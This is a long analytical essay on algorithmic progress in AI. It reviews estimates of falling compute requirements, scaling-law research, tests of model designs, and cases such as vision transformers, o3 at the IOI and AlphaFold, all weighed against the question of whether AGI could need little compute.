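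The method is also noisy. One of MIRI's lines covers less than seven months of models and implies an almost 30,000-fold fall per year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic said such results showed that the method was unreliable, and that later models were more likely to have been tuned to the tests. The author replied that only the exact number was unreliable, since most of the lines still fell much faster than threefold per year. The critic's own expectations were similar to the author's. He predicted about a 13-fold fall over the following year for models near the top of the index, though he thought this would overstate true algorithmic progress.

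Estimates that agree may not support each other if they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that imply halving times of six to eight months, and points out that two concern the cost of training a model while the third concerns the cost of running one.

Ho's own best guess, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. He accepts Parker Whitfill's criticism that the 2024 formula wrongly treats all companies as having equally good methods at any one time. If companies with better methods also use more compute, for example, the formula can attribute progress to the wrong cause. Ho thinks this could make the estimate substantially too high or too low.

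### Data as a source of algorithmic progress

These studies count anything that saves compute as algorithmic progress, including better training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data is the main source of this progress. If he is right, the estimates are poor evidence about how many ideas the field has had.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better model designs by training designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 on public text collections from each of those years. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collection came from a far larger sweep of the web, filtered using a program trained to predict which pages improve a model. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and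 better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

Multiplying the two savings would give a factor of 44, but Patel and Han report a joint improvement of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years. This is also well below Ho's estimates, and Patel and Han attribute the gap partly to the small size of their experiments. They think data quality may matter less for larger models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also argue that the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible, since networks tend to become unstable as they grow.

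Progress through data is mixed evidence for compact designs. A filter for web pages can be a short program based on a simple idea. But it improves the content a model learns from, so this progress fits Hanson's emphasis on content better than the expectation that a few insights into architecture would be enough.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They trained small transformers, removed one modern component at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed. Most components cut compute by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers, cut it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, less than the 21.7 they would have got by multiplying the separate savings. Even with generous allowances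 for improvements they did not test, the total stayed below a factor of 100.

They argue that most of the missing gain comes from inventions that save more as compute grows. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in order and carries a memory forward. With ten times the compute, a transformer's avoidable error falls by about 19% and an LSTM's by about 14%, so the gap widens. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach the best level they compared.

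Gundlach and colleagues extend these trends to the training runs of 2023 and get a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more text accounts for a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total.

The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 training runs used about 100,000 times as much compute as the largest LSTM runs. If the difference between the two slopes is 25% smaller or larger than measured, the total could be anything from 485 to 35,860, even with the starting point fixed. There was also little earlier research on scaling LSTMs to guide the experiments, so tuning LSTMs as carefully as people have tuned transformers might narrow the gap. The direction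 of the result is more certain than its size, because the gap widened within the range tested.

Their work also reveals a problem with any single yearly rate of algorithmic progress. Recent transformers often use only some of their parameters for each word, a design called a mixture of experts, which needs about half the compute of an ordinary transformer at any scale. A series of such models trained with more and more compute appears to gain about 63% in efficiency every year when compared with LSTMs, but gains nothing after the initial factor of 2 when compared with ordinary transformers. A study can therefore report rapid algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything, because people are training existing designs with more compute.

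### Consequences for few ideas and little compute

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, one new architecture and one corrected ratio would explain most of a decade's gains, which fits the expectation of few key ideas. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues fits it less well. They put the transformer's saving at a factor of about 7, only a fifth of the total gain from better methods, so most of the gain came from many smaller improvements, as Hanson expected. The two results differ largely because in Ho and colleagues' main formula an invention can't become more valuable with scale. They also tried versions in which the benefit of scale changed over time, and these predicted the data about equally well. The historical record alone is therefore not enough to tell whether progress came from a steady stream of small ideas or from a few ideas that became more valuable as compute grew.

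The favorable result also depends on what one calls an idea, because the transformer combines several techniques. Gundlach and colleagues measured progress from LSTMs to transformers, and the number of ideas between transformers and AGI could be quite different.

The yearly rates at which better methods reduce the compute needed seem encouraging at first for AGI on little compute. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A 2008 desktop computer doing 50 billion operations a second would complete about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ in a year, roughly 200,000 times fewer. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 each year, they would close that gap in about 11 years. It would take a little over four years at MIRI's median rate and 27 years at Patel and Han's rate.

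These sums assume that the savings apply equally at every scale, but the evidence is against that. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms may have produced only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. Ho and colleagues warned in 2024 that their results were not compelling evidence that anyone could train a very small model to match a much larger one. Most of the methods that won are ones that benefit from more compute. This counts against training an AGI with little compute, but much less against Yudkowsky's desktop estimate, which was only about running one.

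### Limits on what past rates can show

Compute and methods have improved together throughout the recorded period, and each helps to produce the other. Cheaper compute lets researchers try more ideas and test them at full scale. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones, so a team without much compute would probably discard it.

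This is a problem for a small group working in a basement, even if the idea it needs is simple. It also matters for seed AI, which has to find improvements that work without more compute if it runs on a fixed set of machines. In economists' models of this process, the improvements can build on each other and accelerate if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Epoch AI's review reports estimates on both sides of that threshold, and Ho notes that the models behind them leave out the part of past progress that came from larger training runs.

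None of this rules out a method unlike any that people have tried. The regressions cover only a few decades of inventions, and an average over those years is weak evidence of how large the largest one could be. A study of LSTMs before 2017 would not have shown that another architecture would scale better. After reviewing the evidence, Ho thinks a runaway improvement in software is less likely than he had thought. He still gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year, which is roughly the gap between the computation used to train GPT-3 and what a 2008 desktop could do in a year.

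## Scaling-law experiments and the effect of model design

The yearly rates of algorithmic progress come from comparing programs that differ in many ways at once. Scaling-law experiments are more controlled. Researchers train many versions of one design, changing only its size, training data or compute, and fit a formula to the errors. They can then use the formula to estimate how far the errors would fall with more compute. If they do the same for a second design, they can also see whether its errors fall faster or are just lower from the start.

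### Power laws in four kinds of task

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tried this on translation, text prediction, image labeling and speech recognition. They cut each training set into random subsets, each about twice as large as the last, and looked for the best network size for each one. The largest subset was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest, and the experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

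In each task, the error on new examples followed a power law over much of the range:

error = *k* × *m*<sup>−*s*</sup>

Here *m* is the number of training examples, and *k* and *s* are constants that the researchers fit to the results. The formula gives a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. A smaller *k* lowers the whole line (a change of offset), and a larger *s* makes it fall more steeply (a change of slope).

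Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent *s* of 1/2 or 1, but the measured values were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. With an exponent of 1/2, halving the error would take four times as much data. In speech recognition *s* was 0.299, so halving the error takes about ten times as much. In next-word prediction *s* was only 0.0656, so halving the error would take about 39,000 times as much. That last figure is an extrapolation, because the largest subset of text was only 400 times the size of the smallest.

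The power law also has limits for both small and large datasets. With fewer than about 25 pictures of each kind of object, the image networks did little better than guessing. Hestness and colleagues expected that, with enough data, the error would stop falling at some level above zero, partly because some examples have wrong labels.

### Kaplan's formulas for language models

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar experiments with transformers and also varied compute. They measured error as loss. A language model gives a probability *p* to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the loss is the average of −ln *p*, in nats, for the tokens that actually came next. A loss of 3 nats means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 nats means about 14%.

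They fitted three formulas:

*L* = (*N*<sub>c</sub>/*N*)<sup>0.076</sup>

*L* = (*D*<sub>c</sub>/*D*)<sup>0.095</sup>

*L* = (*C*<sub>c</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters (excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions), *D* the number of training tokens and *C* the training compute, assuming it is used as efficiently as possible. *N*<sub>c</sub>, *D*<sub>c</sub> and *C*<sub>c</sub> are constants that depend on how the text is split into tokens. Each formula applies when the other two quantities do not limit performance. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and the trend in compute covered eight orders of magnitude.

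According to the third formula, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>1/0.05</sup> = 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much compute. This number is very sensitive to the exponent. A cruder fit in the same paper, from runs that all processed the same amount of text per step, gives an exponent of 0.057, which lowers the factor to about 190,000.

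The formulas cannot hold indefinitely, because they let the loss fall to zero and nobody can predict text perfectly. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that the formulas would start to contradict each other at roughly 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a loss of about 1.7 nats, although the compute figure could be ten times too high or too low. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away, but GPT-3 used about a third of that compute later that year.

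### Hoffmann's formula and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula includes a floor:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

*E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Together, these two terms make up the reducible part. The fit gave *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

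The effect of more compute depends on how we divide it between network size and training text. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with fixed compute a larger network has to train on less text. If *N* grows as *C*<sup>*a*</sup>, *D* can grow as *C*<sup>1−*a*</sup>, and the two reducible terms fall as *C*<sup>−α*a*</sup> and *C*<sup>−β(1−*a*)</sup>. The best division makes them fall equally fast, which gives *a* = β/(α + β). The whole reducible part then falls as *C*<sup>−αβ/(α + β)</sup>, or about *C*<sup>−0.154</sup>.

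Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that network size and the amount of text should grow about equally. They traced the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for lowering it in every run, so shorter runs performed worse than they could have.

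DeepMind tested the new advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on most tests. In this case, dividing compute better between parameters and training data also made the model a quarter of the size, which reduced the memory it needed.

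The fitted numbers contained a mistake, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colors and positions of the dots in a published graph, refitted the formula, and got *E* = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Hoffmann's team had reported a range of uncertainty so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the team's lead authors confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The original numbers implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected numbers imply about 20, which agrees with the team's other two methods.

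| Fit | What falls | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve it | Cut from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 0.050 | About 1,000,000 times | 11% |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible part | 0.154 | About 90 times | 30% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible part | 0.178 | About 50 times | 34% |

### What the formulas imply for a small computer

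The factors of a million and 50 describe different quantities, so quoting only the first can make compute look useless, and quoting only the second can make it look powerful. In the corrected formula, for example, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97 nats, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would cut the reducible part by a third but the whole loss by less than 3%. Halving the whole loss would be impossible because it can't fall below 1.82 nats.

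It is hard to say which of these quantities matters more for AGI. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the distance from the floor may be the better measure, since a small decrease in it could mean a large improvement in what a model can do. They pointed out that adding random tokens to a text would raise every model's loss without making any model worse. But the floor is an estimate from the fit, and the correction moved it by 0.12 nats, which is most of Chinchilla's reducible loss.

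The formula also lets us estimate what a 2008 desktop computer could have trained with 2022 methods. The smallest combination in Hoffmann's range, 70 million parameters and 5 billion tokens, takes about 2.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations, slightly more than our example desktop could do in a year. The resulting model would fall far short of AGI. Its predicted loss is 3.3 nats, which means that it would typically give the right token a probability of 4%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla.

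There is a similar limit on memory. According to the corrected formula, a transformer of this kind would need at least 11 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss, even with unlimited text. At two bytes each, the parameters would take up about 21 gigabytes, also too much for a typical desktop of 2008. Better text or a better design could lower either limit, because the formula describes one family of transformers trained on one collection of text.

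### Offsets, slopes and their value

Hestness and colleagues concluded that better designs changed the offset but not the slope. They compared LSTMs with recurrent highway networks, which also read text in order but are built quite differently, and found the same slope to within about 1%. LSTMs with four layers did 1.5% worse than those with two but improved equally fast with more data. Two quite different speech recognizers also had the same slope. Replacing the basic training method with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter, lowered the error by about 5% but hardly changed the slope.

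A design that changes only the offset can still matter a lot when the curve is nearly flat. With the exponent of about 0.095 that Hestness and colleagues measured in that test, a design that lowers the error by 5% has the same effect as about 1.7 times as much data. With Kaplan's exponent for compute, one that lowers the loss by 10% has the same effect as about eight times as much compute. A series of such designs could therefore reduce the compute needed by a large factor.

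A steeper slope might not help a small computer. If two designs do equally well with little compute and one improves faster as compute grows, the advantage goes to whoever has a data center. An AGI trained on a desktop would need a design that is already much better at small scale. The failure to find steeper slopes is therefore weak evidence against desktop AGI. The small savings that Gundlach and colleagues measured at small scale are stronger evidence against it.

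### Designs that scale differently

Kaplan and colleagues found that a transformer's shape hardly affects its loss when the number of parameters is fixed. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. A network with six very wide layers had a loss within 3% of that of one with 48 narrower layers.

The move from LSTMs to transformers made a bigger difference. Kaplan and colleagues trained both on the same text and found that LSTMs predicted the early tokens of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones. A transformer uses attention to draw directly on any earlier token and give more weight to the relevant ones, whereas an LSTM has only its memory of them. Gundlach and colleagues later found that the gap also widens with compute. Hestness's result held among recurrent networks but did not extend to transformers.

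Since then, people have proposed many changes to the transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 of them in networks of about 220 million parameters, and most gave no real improvement. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 newer ones in networks of 1.2 billion parameters. After correction for the number of comparisons, two changes helped and five did harm. The better of the two raised the average score on 12 tests from 48.3% to 49.2%. With the other, training broke down on all three attempts in a network of 3 billion parameters.

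Zhao and colleagues used the same training settings for every design, except for a few specific to each one. This makes the comparison fair in one way, but it favors designs similar to the one the settings were chosen for. The results are still good evidence that published improvements often depend on the conditions their inventors tested them in.

These two studies test changes at only one or two model sizes, so they provide little evidence about slopes. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) measured slopes directly by training over 100 models with between 15 million and 40 billion parameters. All were trained for the same number of steps, so the extra compute went into larger networks rather than more text. The table shows how quickly some of the designs improved with compute, first at predicting text and then, after further training, on language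 tests. The numbers are on a different scale from Kaplan's exponents, but a higher number always means faster improvement.

| Design | Slope for predicting text | Slope for language tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Universal Transformer, which uses the same layer repeatedly | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Evolved Transformer, which a computer search found | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Lightweight convolutions | 0.32 | 0.13 |
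| MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention with fixed mixing | 0.32 | −0.03 |
| Performer, which uses a cheaper form of attention | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| ALBERT, which shares parameters among all layers | 0.08 | −0.12 |

Design can change the slope, but every alternative in this comparison made it worse. Some performed at least as well as the standard transformer at small sizes but fell behind at larger ones, so testing them only on small networks would have been misleading. This conflicts with a suggestion by Hestness and colleagues that researchers could find good designs on small data sets and then scale them up.

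Designs that reuse parameters matter here because they might let an AGI fit in a small memory. The largest Universal Transformer performed nearly as well as a standard transformer with 2.6 times as many parameters, and needed about 80% as much arithmetic to process a text. Kaplan and colleagues also found that reusing parameters gave slightly better results for a given size, but used more compute per parameter. ALBERT, which took reuse further, performed badly, although Tay and colleagues think this was partly because their version shared more parameters than usual. Reuse can therefore save some memory, but nobody in these experiments used it to shrink a network drastically without making it worse.

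In at least one area, more elaborate designs improve faster with compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks to predict the forces between atoms. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it, and some networks have this symmetry built in. These networks improved faster with compute than those that had to learn the symmetry, and the ones that represented it in more detail improved faster still. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that people should not leave a model to discover such symmetries. This contradicts Sutton's advice against building in symmetries. But predicting these forces is a narrow task with an exact symmetry, and nobody knows of a comparable symmetry for language or general reasoning.

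### Reinforcement learning and ceilings

Developers now also spend a lot of compute on reinforcement learning after pre-training. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how performance improves in this phase. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), in a later revision, writes as:

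*r* = *r*<sub>0</sub> + (*A* − *r*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 + (*C*<sub>mid</sub>/*C*)<sup>*B*</sup>)

Here *r* is the average reward, such as the share of mathematical problems the model solves, and *r*<sub>0</sub> is its starting value. *A* is the ceiling the reward approaches as compute *C* grows. *C*<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half the total gain, and *B* controls how steeply the reward rises.

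Suppose a model starts out solving 20% of the problems, has a ceiling (*A*) of 60% and gets halfway from 20% to 60% after 1,000 GPU-hours, with *B* = 1. It solves 40% of the problems after 1,000 GPU-hours, about 56% after 10,000 and just under 60% after 100,000. If a better method raised *B* to 2, the model would get to just under 60% after only 10,000 GPU-hours, but developers would still have to change something that raises *A* to get it past 60%.

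According to the survey, using a larger model helps most. A mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute to match and then pass an ordinary model with 8 billion parameters. Letting the model write longer answers and using more examples per training step also raised the limit on performance, but slowed early progress. All three changes use more compute in some form, so these results don't favor insight over scale. They do show that adding compute to a fixed method can stop helping, and that comparing methods early in training can favor the one with the lower limit.

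Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of long reinforcement learning runs fairly accurately from the early part, including for one run that used 100,000 GPU-hours. The performance ceiling estimated by such a fit is specific to one model, method and set of problems, so it does not establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

### Whether pre-training gains continue

Under Hoffmann's formula, pre-training should keep improving models, with the loss falling toward the floor, as long as developers keep enlarging both the network and the supply of text. If the supply of text stops growing, the third term, which depends on the amount of text, stops shrinking. In the corrected fit, that term makes up nearly half of Chinchilla's reducible loss at 1.4 trillion training tokens, and a larger network would not reduce it.

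The amount of text needed becomes very large as models grow. By one of Hoffmann's methods, a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 27 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 292 trillion. Developers can use a different ratio of text to parameters, repeat text or improve its quality, but the simple formula does not show how much each would help.

Researchers are also still revising the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the relation between compute and the lowest achievable loss was slightly curved, so predictions based on small models differed from those based on large ones. *Skaling* (2026) compares their formula with a newer one on several collections of training runs. In one test, Hoffmann's formula had about six times the error of the newer one when predicting runs far outside those used for the fit. In another, which used a fuller set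 of runs for the fit, the two formulas did about equally well. Two formulas can therefore give similar predictions for existing models but different predictions for much larger ones.

There is little public evidence about the largest models, because the companies that train them rarely publish their losses. Zhao and colleagues say that controlled comparisons of designs usually use models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Better scores for new products do not show how much pre-training contributed, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also raise scores. The scaling-law experiments show no sign of a sudden end to the gains from pre-training, but they cannot rule out that the gains at the largest scale are already smaller than the formulas predict.

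### From falling loss to AGI

Even if the curves continue, there are two problems with the argument that AGI will come from more compute. The argument is that existing methods improve predictably with compute and new designs seldom improve the slope.

First, loss measures how well a model predicts text, not what it can do. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, replacing the usual form of attention with sigmoid attention raised the loss by only 2.4%. By Kaplan's exponent, training with about 40% less compute would have the same effect on loss. But the average score on the 12 tests fell from 48% to 32%. Tay and colleagues also found designs that predicted text fairly well but did poorly on language tests. Loss is a better guide when the design stays the same. Kaplan and colleagues found that models with a lower loss on their training text also did better on other kinds of text, but they warned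 that a smooth fall in loss could hide sudden changes in ability. The formulas do not give the loss an AGI would have, or show whether a system that only predicts text could become one.

The second problem is that a formula fitted to one family of methods can't be used to predict how other methods scale. The power laws fit Yudkowsky's claim that crude algorithms need exponentially more compute for each equal step of improvement, since every further halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute by the same large factor. He could say that transformers are crude in this sense. There is also some theoretical room for better methods. Hoffmann and colleagues mention exponents of 1/2 for simpler cases and encourage researchers to improve on the paper's values of α and β. If both reached 1/2, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute instead of 50 or 90. This would be a large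 improvement, but compute would still grow exponentially with the number of halvings.

Defenders of scale can reply that decades of design changes have rarely moved the exponent, which is well supported for variants of the transformer but too strong a claim about machine learning in general. Few people measured such exponents before 2017, and *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024) notes that comparatively little research has examined how built-in assumptions affect scaling, perhaps because the transformer is so well established. The transformer itself seems to have improved the exponent, and so did built-in symmetry in predicting atomic forces. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports that the same kinds of law appear across different networks and data sets, but with different exponents. On this record, any one attempt is unlikely to improve the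 exponent by much, but a large improvement has not been ruled out.

The same results are fairly encouraging for a design with short code or few key ideas. If depth and width hardly matter and most proposed changes do nothing, the useful part of the transformer's design may be small. One could object that the settings, the choice of text and the engineering needed to train large networks also contain ideas, and that these experiments mostly held them fixed.

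The experiments show little about how an AGI would work. Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. A developer can often predict a model's loss before training it, but can't tell from that prediction how the model will carry out any particular task.

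## Head-to-head tests of built-in knowledge against learning at scale

A more direct test of Sutton's claim compares two systems on the same task, one with human knowledge of the task built in and one that has to learn that knowledge. Few such comparisons are clean, because the two systems usually also differ in age, training data or compute. Some of the cleanest come from image recognition.

### Convolution against plain transformers

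Convolution builds two assumptions about pictures into a network: nearby pixels belong together, and an object looks the same wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, tested how well a network could do with almost none of this built in. They cut each picture into small square patches, turned each patch into a list of numbers, and fed the lists to an ordinary transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Before training, the network has no information about which patches are neighbors and must learn this from examples.

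They compared these vision transformers with ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks. The transformers scored a few percentage points below ResNets of similar size after training on the 1.3 million pictures of ImageNet, but scored higher than them after training on JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million pictures. To check that the amount of data was responsible, the team also trained on random parts of JFT. One transformer did much worse than a ResNet that took about as long to run when both were trained on 9 million pictures, but did better with 90 million or more.

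The largest transformer labeled 88.55% of ImageNet's test pictures correctly after 2,500 core-days of training (one core-day is one TPU core running for a day). The best ResNet got 87.54% after 9,900 core-days. In a more controlled comparison, transformers needed two to four times less compute than ResNets for the same accuracy. Putting convolutional layers in front of a transformer helped when compute was low, but the benefit disappeared in larger models. The transformers also learned some of what convolution builds in, such as attending only to nearby patches in parts of their early layers.

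Three years later, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) challenged this apparent win for learning in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*. They argued that such comparisons often used old convolutional networks and gave the best transformers more compute. They trained NFNet, a purely convolutional design about as old as the first vision transformers, on roughly 4 billion labeled pictures, adjusting only simple training settings. The table compares the result with published transformers, using Smith and colleagues' estimates of compute.

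| Network | Type | Training compute (TPU-v4 core-hours) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

NFNets run especially well on this type of TPU, so the comparison would be less favorable to them on other chips. A change to the final stage of training raised the NFNet's score to 90.4%. The best earlier NFNet, trained without the extra pictures, had reached 86.8%, so training at scale made far more difference than the choice between the designs in the table. Smith and colleagues conclude that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson".

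This result supports only part of Sutton's argument. He also says that built-in knowledge eventually holds progress back, and convolution didn't do that even with 4 billion pictures. Some of the transformers' early lead probably came from other improvements. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a convolutional network that competed well with transformers after its designers borrowed choices from them step by step. *CoAtNet* (2021) reports that a hybrid of the two approaches matched ViT-G/14 with about two-thirds of the computation, and that a larger hybrid reached 90.88% accuracy.

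### Hand-written strategies in programming contests

People can also add their knowledge after training, when a system chooses which of its answers to submit. In competitive programming, contestants write programs that solve algorithmic puzzles, and hidden tests decide whether the programs work. OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a specialized version of its reasoning model o1, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the strategy that its engineers wrote for the contest:

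1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generate 10,000 programs for each subtask.
2. Use the model to produce 256 random test inputs, and group together the programs that give identical outputs on all of them.
3. Rank the groups by a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failing tests. The engineers tuned the penalties on problems from earlier olympiads.
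4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtasks. When a program solves one subtask, use its outputs to rule out candidates for harder versions.

OpenAI's next model, o3, used much less of this. For each IOI problem it generated 1,024 programs from a single prompt, and the engineers submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to write. During reinforcement learning, o3 had learned to check its own programs, often by writing a slow but simple solution and comparing its outputs with those of the faster program.

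| System | Rating on the contest site Codeforces | IOI 2024 score with 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, no selection strategy | 1,807 | 156 (random choice) |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2,214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2,724 | 396 |

A gold medal took about 360 points. OpenAI concludes that o3's learned techniques removed the need for hand-written ones, but o3 also had much more training, and the paper doesn't compare it with a version of o3 that used o1-ioi's hand-written strategy. The Codeforces ratings show that the extra training helped more than the strategy did. The strategy raised o1-ioi's rating by 407 points, but when neither model used it, o3's rating was 917 points higher than o1-ioi's.

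A more recent system suggests that hand-written strategies still help. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes GenCorrect, a procedure written for two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs, the procedure submits ten that differ from one another, and their scores guide the next round. Over five rounds on the IOI 2025 problems, the smaller model's score rose from 361 to 468 and the larger model's from 344 to 502. The larger model gained more, whereas it should have gained less if scale made such strategies useless. A version tuned for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 problems, above the top human score of 498.27, although the run was unofficial and the organizers did not supervise it.

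Much of the benefit of both strategies comes from coping with the limit of 50 submissions. When OpenAI let o1-ioi submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362 without any selection strategy. Ficek and colleagues calculated that their models would score 461 and 505 if every one of 200 independent attempts counted, almost the same as with GenCorrect. The engineers had therefore built in more knowledge about the contest's rules than about how to solve its problems.

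### AlphaFold 2 and its simpler successors

The strongest evidence for built-in knowledge comes from protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the task is to predict the positions of its atoms from the amino acid sequence. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, a contest in which teams predict unpublished structures. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports that AlphaFold 2 got a summed score of 244.0 in the contest, and the second-placed team got 92.1.

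*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* attributes this accuracy partly to a network based on "the evolutionary, physical and geometric constraints of protein structures". It has several specialized parts:

- It compares the sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein.
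- It keeps a separate record for every pair of amino acids and updates these records in triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
- Its final stage has rotational symmetry built in, so the prediction doesn't depend on which way the protein is facing.

DeepMind also removed parts of the network to see how much each contributed. According to *Starting at Go*, many different mechanisms contributed, and their contributions roughly added up to the whole. At least for this task, the winning design did not depend on one or two insights.

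Later models do without some of these parts. Instead of comparing a protein with related ones, ESMFold uses a language model trained on protein sequences. *SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), built at Apple, also drops the pair records and the triangles. It consists of ordinary transformer layers and learns about rotation from randomly rotated examples. The table gives average scores for how well the predicted shape matches the real one, where 1 is perfect. CASP14 is the harder test.

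| Model | Compares related proteins | Keeps pair records | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| AlphaFlow | Yes | Yes | 0.840 | 0.740 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |

AlphaFold 2 is far ahead of SimpleFold on CASP14, but not all of its lead comes from built-in knowledge. AlphaFold 2 gives a single best guess, which suits a test with one right answer, whereas SimpleFold can produce a range of plausible structures. AlphaFlow, which is AlphaFold 2 trained further to produce such a range, keeps all the specialized parts but scores only 0.020 more than SimpleFold. This comparison may be a little unfair to AlphaFold 2's design, which wasn't intended to produce a range of structures.

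SimpleFold also depends heavily on the models it simplifies. It trained on about nine million structures, only about 160,000 of them from experiments. Nearly all the rest were predictions by AlphaFold 2 or ESMFold, so SimpleFold could learn from them much of what people had designed into those networks. It also uses a separate protein language model with 3 billion parameters. Its results show that a plain transformer can hold the knowledge built into those networks, but they don't show that it could have learned this knowledge from the experimental data alone.

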